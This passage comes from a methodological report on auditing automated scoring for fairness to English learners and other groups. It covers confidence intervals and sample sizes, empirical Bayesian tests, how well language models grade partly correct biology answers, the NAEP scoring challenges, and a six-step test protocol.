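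If English learners' human scores are 0.10 points below those of matched students and their machine scores are 0.25 points below, the machine has widened the gap by 0.15 points. Because the matching does not use the essay ratings, random rater error does not create a false difference. The 0.10-point gap in the human scores is harder to interpret, since raters may be biased, the multiple-choice questions may favour English learners, or English learners may write less well than they read. The method is therefore better at measuring how much a machine adds to the gap than at showing whether the raters are biased.

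### How many students a test needs

Suppose scoring errors, measured in standard deviations of the human scores, have a standard deviation of 0.6, and English learners' average error in a test sample is −0.08. The 95% confidence interval is that average plus or minus 1.96 × 0.6/√n, where n is the number of English learners in the sample.

| English learners in the sample | 95% confidence interval | Chance of detecting a true error of −0.10 |
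|---|---|---|
| 70 | −0.22 to +0.06 | 29% |
| 900 | −0.12 to −0.04 | Over 99% |

With 70 students, the result is compatible both with no error and with an error twice the customary limit. A report of "no significant difference" would be weak evidence that the error is small, because the test would miss a true error of −0.10 about 71% of the time. With 900 students, the machine clearly scores too low on average, but the interval still extends past −0.10, so the programme cannot claim to have met the limit.

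*Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026), a general study of machine learning, distinguishes certification, which verifies that a model meets a fairness requirement, from flagging, which identifies groups the model treats differently. Testing a correction requires certification, which takes more students than flagging. To have an 80% chance that the whole interval will fall within 0.10 of zero, the programme needs about 380 English learners if the true error is zero, and about 1,130 if it is 0.05. *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits* (2023) likewise notes that samples must grow as the true disparity approaches the tolerated one. It also advises against automatically testing equal numbers from each group, because the group with more variable results needs a larger sample.

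Unscored responses may help when human scores are scarce. In *Can I Trust My Fairness Metric?*, Ji, Smyth and Steyvers (2020) use a statistical model to combine a few labelled cases with many unlabelled ones, and they estimate group fairness more accurately than from the labelled cases alone. Their evidence comes from general machine learning. In automated scoring, the approach would depend on the scoring model's confidence being a good guide to its errors in every group, and a programme would need human scores to check this.

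### The empirical Bayesian test

*An Empirical Bayesian Approach for Testing the Fairness of Automated Scoring* (December 2025) proposes a test designed partly for small groups. The test combines empirical Bayesian estimation with loss functions, which assign a penalty to each kind of wrong conclusion. According to the paper's abstract, the method is robust to small samples and outperforms traditional approaches.

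A simplified example illustrates the general idea. Empirical Bayesian methods use the results for all groups to estimate how much groups usually differ, then pull each group's result towards the average. Suppose true average errors are centred on zero and vary between groups with a standard deviation of τ = 0.05. The adjusted estimate for a group with an observed error of d is

$$\hat d=\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+SE^2}\,d$$

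where SE is the standard error. If the observed error is −0.15 and individual errors again have a standard deviation of 0.6, a group of 70 gets an adjusted estimate of −0.05 and a group of 900 gets −0.13. The probability that the machine scores the group more than 0.10 too low is about 11% for the small group and 94% for the large one.

The decision then depends on how harmful each kind of error is. If missing an unfair score is four times as harmful as a false alarm, the programme should act when the probability exceeds 20%, so it would investigate only the large group. If a miss is ten times as harmful, the threshold falls to about 9% and the programme should investigate both groups. A programme that uses a conventional significance test with a 5% threshold makes this choice implicitly.

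For small groups, the adjustment may hide a real problem, because it pulls a group's result towards the others even if the machine treats that group very differently. The assumption that groups are similar is least safe for a group whose writing is unusual, such as students with a rare disability.

### Errors that group averages hide

Individual fairness requires a model to give similar responses similar scores. In symbols,

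$$|M(x)-M(y)|\le L\,d(x,y)$$

where d(x,y) is the distance between two responses and L is the largest change in score allowed per unit of distance. The difficulty is choosing d. If a language model measures the distance, it may place two science answers far apart because one contains grammatical errors, and the condition would then permit the very difference that the test should detect. Editing real answers avoids this. A developer can correct the grammar in an English learner's science answer, leave its content unchanged and score it again. Any change in the score is an error, and no human rating is necessary to see it.

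Average accuracy can also hide differences between score levels. In *Quality-Conditioned Agreement in Automated Short Answer Scoring*, Gurin Schleifer, Ariely and colleagues (2026) examined 152 Israeli high-school students' answers to two biology questions, on how smoking and anaemia affect exercise. A biology education expert had marked each answer on ten yes-or-no criteria. The table gives the average number of criteria on which each grader disagreed with the expert. The language models received ten marked examples for each criterion, while the researchers trained the BERT-based model on answers from 669 students. The middle columns average the results for scores of 4, 5, 6 and 7.

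| Grader | Smoking: score 0 | Scores 4–7 | Score 10 | Anaemia: score 0 | Scores 4–7 | Score 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second human expert | 0 | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| BERT-based model | 0.09 | 1.19 | 0.27 | 0.17 | 1.26 | 1.18 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.10 | 2.59 | 0.09 | 0.71 | 2.51 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.80 | 1.37 | 0.09 | 5.57 | 3.95 | 2.18 |

GPT-5.2 agreed with the expert on nearly all criteria for fully correct answers but disagreed on about a quarter of the criteria for partly correct ones. The second human expert showed no such drop in agreement, so the partly correct answers were not ambiguous, at least to two experts who had worked on the rubric together. Each question had only 152 answers spread over 11 score levels, so the figure for any one level is imprecise, but the pattern appeared in every GPT version tested. Newer models have since replaced both language models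 in the table.

Gurin Schleifer and colleagues did not compare subgroups, but a model that is less accurate on some parts of the scale can also be less accurate for some subgroups. If half of one group's answers and a quarter of another's are partly correct, and the rest are at the extremes, GPT-5.2's results on the smoking question imply about 1.6 wrongly scored criteria per answer in the first group and 1.1 in the second. The researchers suggest letting the machine score answers it places at the extremes and sending the others to a person.

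Average errors for single characteristics can also hide errors for combinations of them. Suppose an engine's scores are, on average, 0.2 points too low for girls who are English learners and boys who are not, and 0.2 points too high for boys who are English learners and girls who are not. If the four groups are the same size, these errors cancel out, and the average error is zero for English learners, for other students, for girls and for boys.

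Testing every combination means smaller groups and more false alarms. With the 96 combinations possible in ASAP 2.0, tests at the 5% level would flag about five even if the engine were perfectly fair. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) deals with the small groups by using an ordinary large-sample test for common combinations and a Bayesian one for rare ones. Its tests detect unequal outcomes, so a scoring programme would have to adapt them to scoring error.

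### The NAEP mathematics challenge

The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) tests a representative sample of American students and reports results for groups, not individuals. An average scoring error for one group would therefore distort that group's published results. In spring 2023, the National Center for Education Statistics, which runs NAEP, held a competition to score ten mathematics questions from grades 4 and 8. Teams trained their models on 251,370 human-scored responses, then submitted scores for another 27,930 whose human scores they had not seen. According to Morris and colleagues, who were on one of the two winning teams, the organisers defined bias as an SMD above 0.10 between any two demographic groups.

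The Institute of Education Sciences' official account, *NAEP Math Item Automated Scoring Data Challenge Results* (2023), reports no substantive differences by English-learner status, race or ethnicity, sex or disability. Two parts of the design were sound. The organisers evaluated scores on responses the teams could not use for tuning, and judges required a fairness analysis from each team before considering its accuracy. But the account gives no subgroup figures or confidence intervals.

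The winning team's published figures are not a good substitute. Morris and colleagues report that none of their SMDs exceeded 0.000000016, but chance alone should produce differences hundreds of thousands of times larger. The SMDs also conflict with their regression analysis, in which American Indian and Alaska Native students' scoring errors were 0.02 points lower than White students' (with a standard error of 0.006). The reported SMDs are therefore almost certainly a calculation or reporting mistake. The regression result is more credible and shows only a small difference, but it averages over ten questions, so it could miss opposite errors on different questions that cancel out.

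An earlier NAEP competition, on reading, shows why the choice of groups matters. NAEP-AS-Challenge's *reading-prediction*, the organisers' online repository, compares results by gender and by race or ethnicity, and every difference for the winning models is within a limit of 0.15. Yet the Institute of Education Sciences later reported significant bias for English learners on some reading questions. The test sets also had only 396 to 572 responses per question. If a tenth came from English learners, the confidence interval for their average error on one question would be about ±0.17 standard deviations.

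Mark Schneider, then the institute's director, and John Whitmer wrote that every team in the mathematics competition passed basic fairness tests, but that none assessed bias more fully. Sobieski (2023) reposted their remarks to a mailing list.

### A test protocol

A programme can combine these safeguards in six steps:

1. **Fix the aim in advance.** Before fitting the correction, write down which groups to test, which measures to use and which limits to apply. The measures should include average signed error, a comparison of students matched on ability or true score, and squared error within each group. The last guards against corrections like those that Stinar and Bosch tested, which made predictions more equal but barely better than chance.
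2. **Separate the data by student.** Use one set of students to train the model, another to choose settings and cut-offs, and a third for a single final test. Suppose ten versions of a model all score English learners 0.10 standard deviations too low, and a developer tests each on a separate sample of 70. There is a 59% chance that at least one version will appear to have an average error within 0.02 of zero.
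3. **Obtain two independent human ratings for each test response.** Include extra responses from small groups and from high-scoring English learners, who are otherwise scarce.
4. **Score the same responses with and without the correction.** If the correction raises a tenth of English learners' grades by one point, 70 students are enough to estimate the average change to within 0.07 points. Comparing two separate samples of 70, with errors that have a standard deviation of 0.6 points, would give a margin of 0.20. The human ratings are still needed to show whether the changes made the grades more accurate.
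5. **Judge the interval as well as the average.** The correction passes for a group if the whole confidence interval is within the limit, and it fails if the whole interval is outside. Any other result is inconclusive and calls for more data or continued human scoring.
6. **Repeat the test when conditions change.** New essay questions, a different mix of students, a new model version or reworded instructions can all alter the errors. Claude Opus 4.5 disagreed with the biology expert on an average of 0.91 criteria per answer for the smoking question and 3.86 for the anaemia question, although the two questions shared a rubric. Texas already sends a random sample of responses to human raters, which could supply the data for regular checks of each group.
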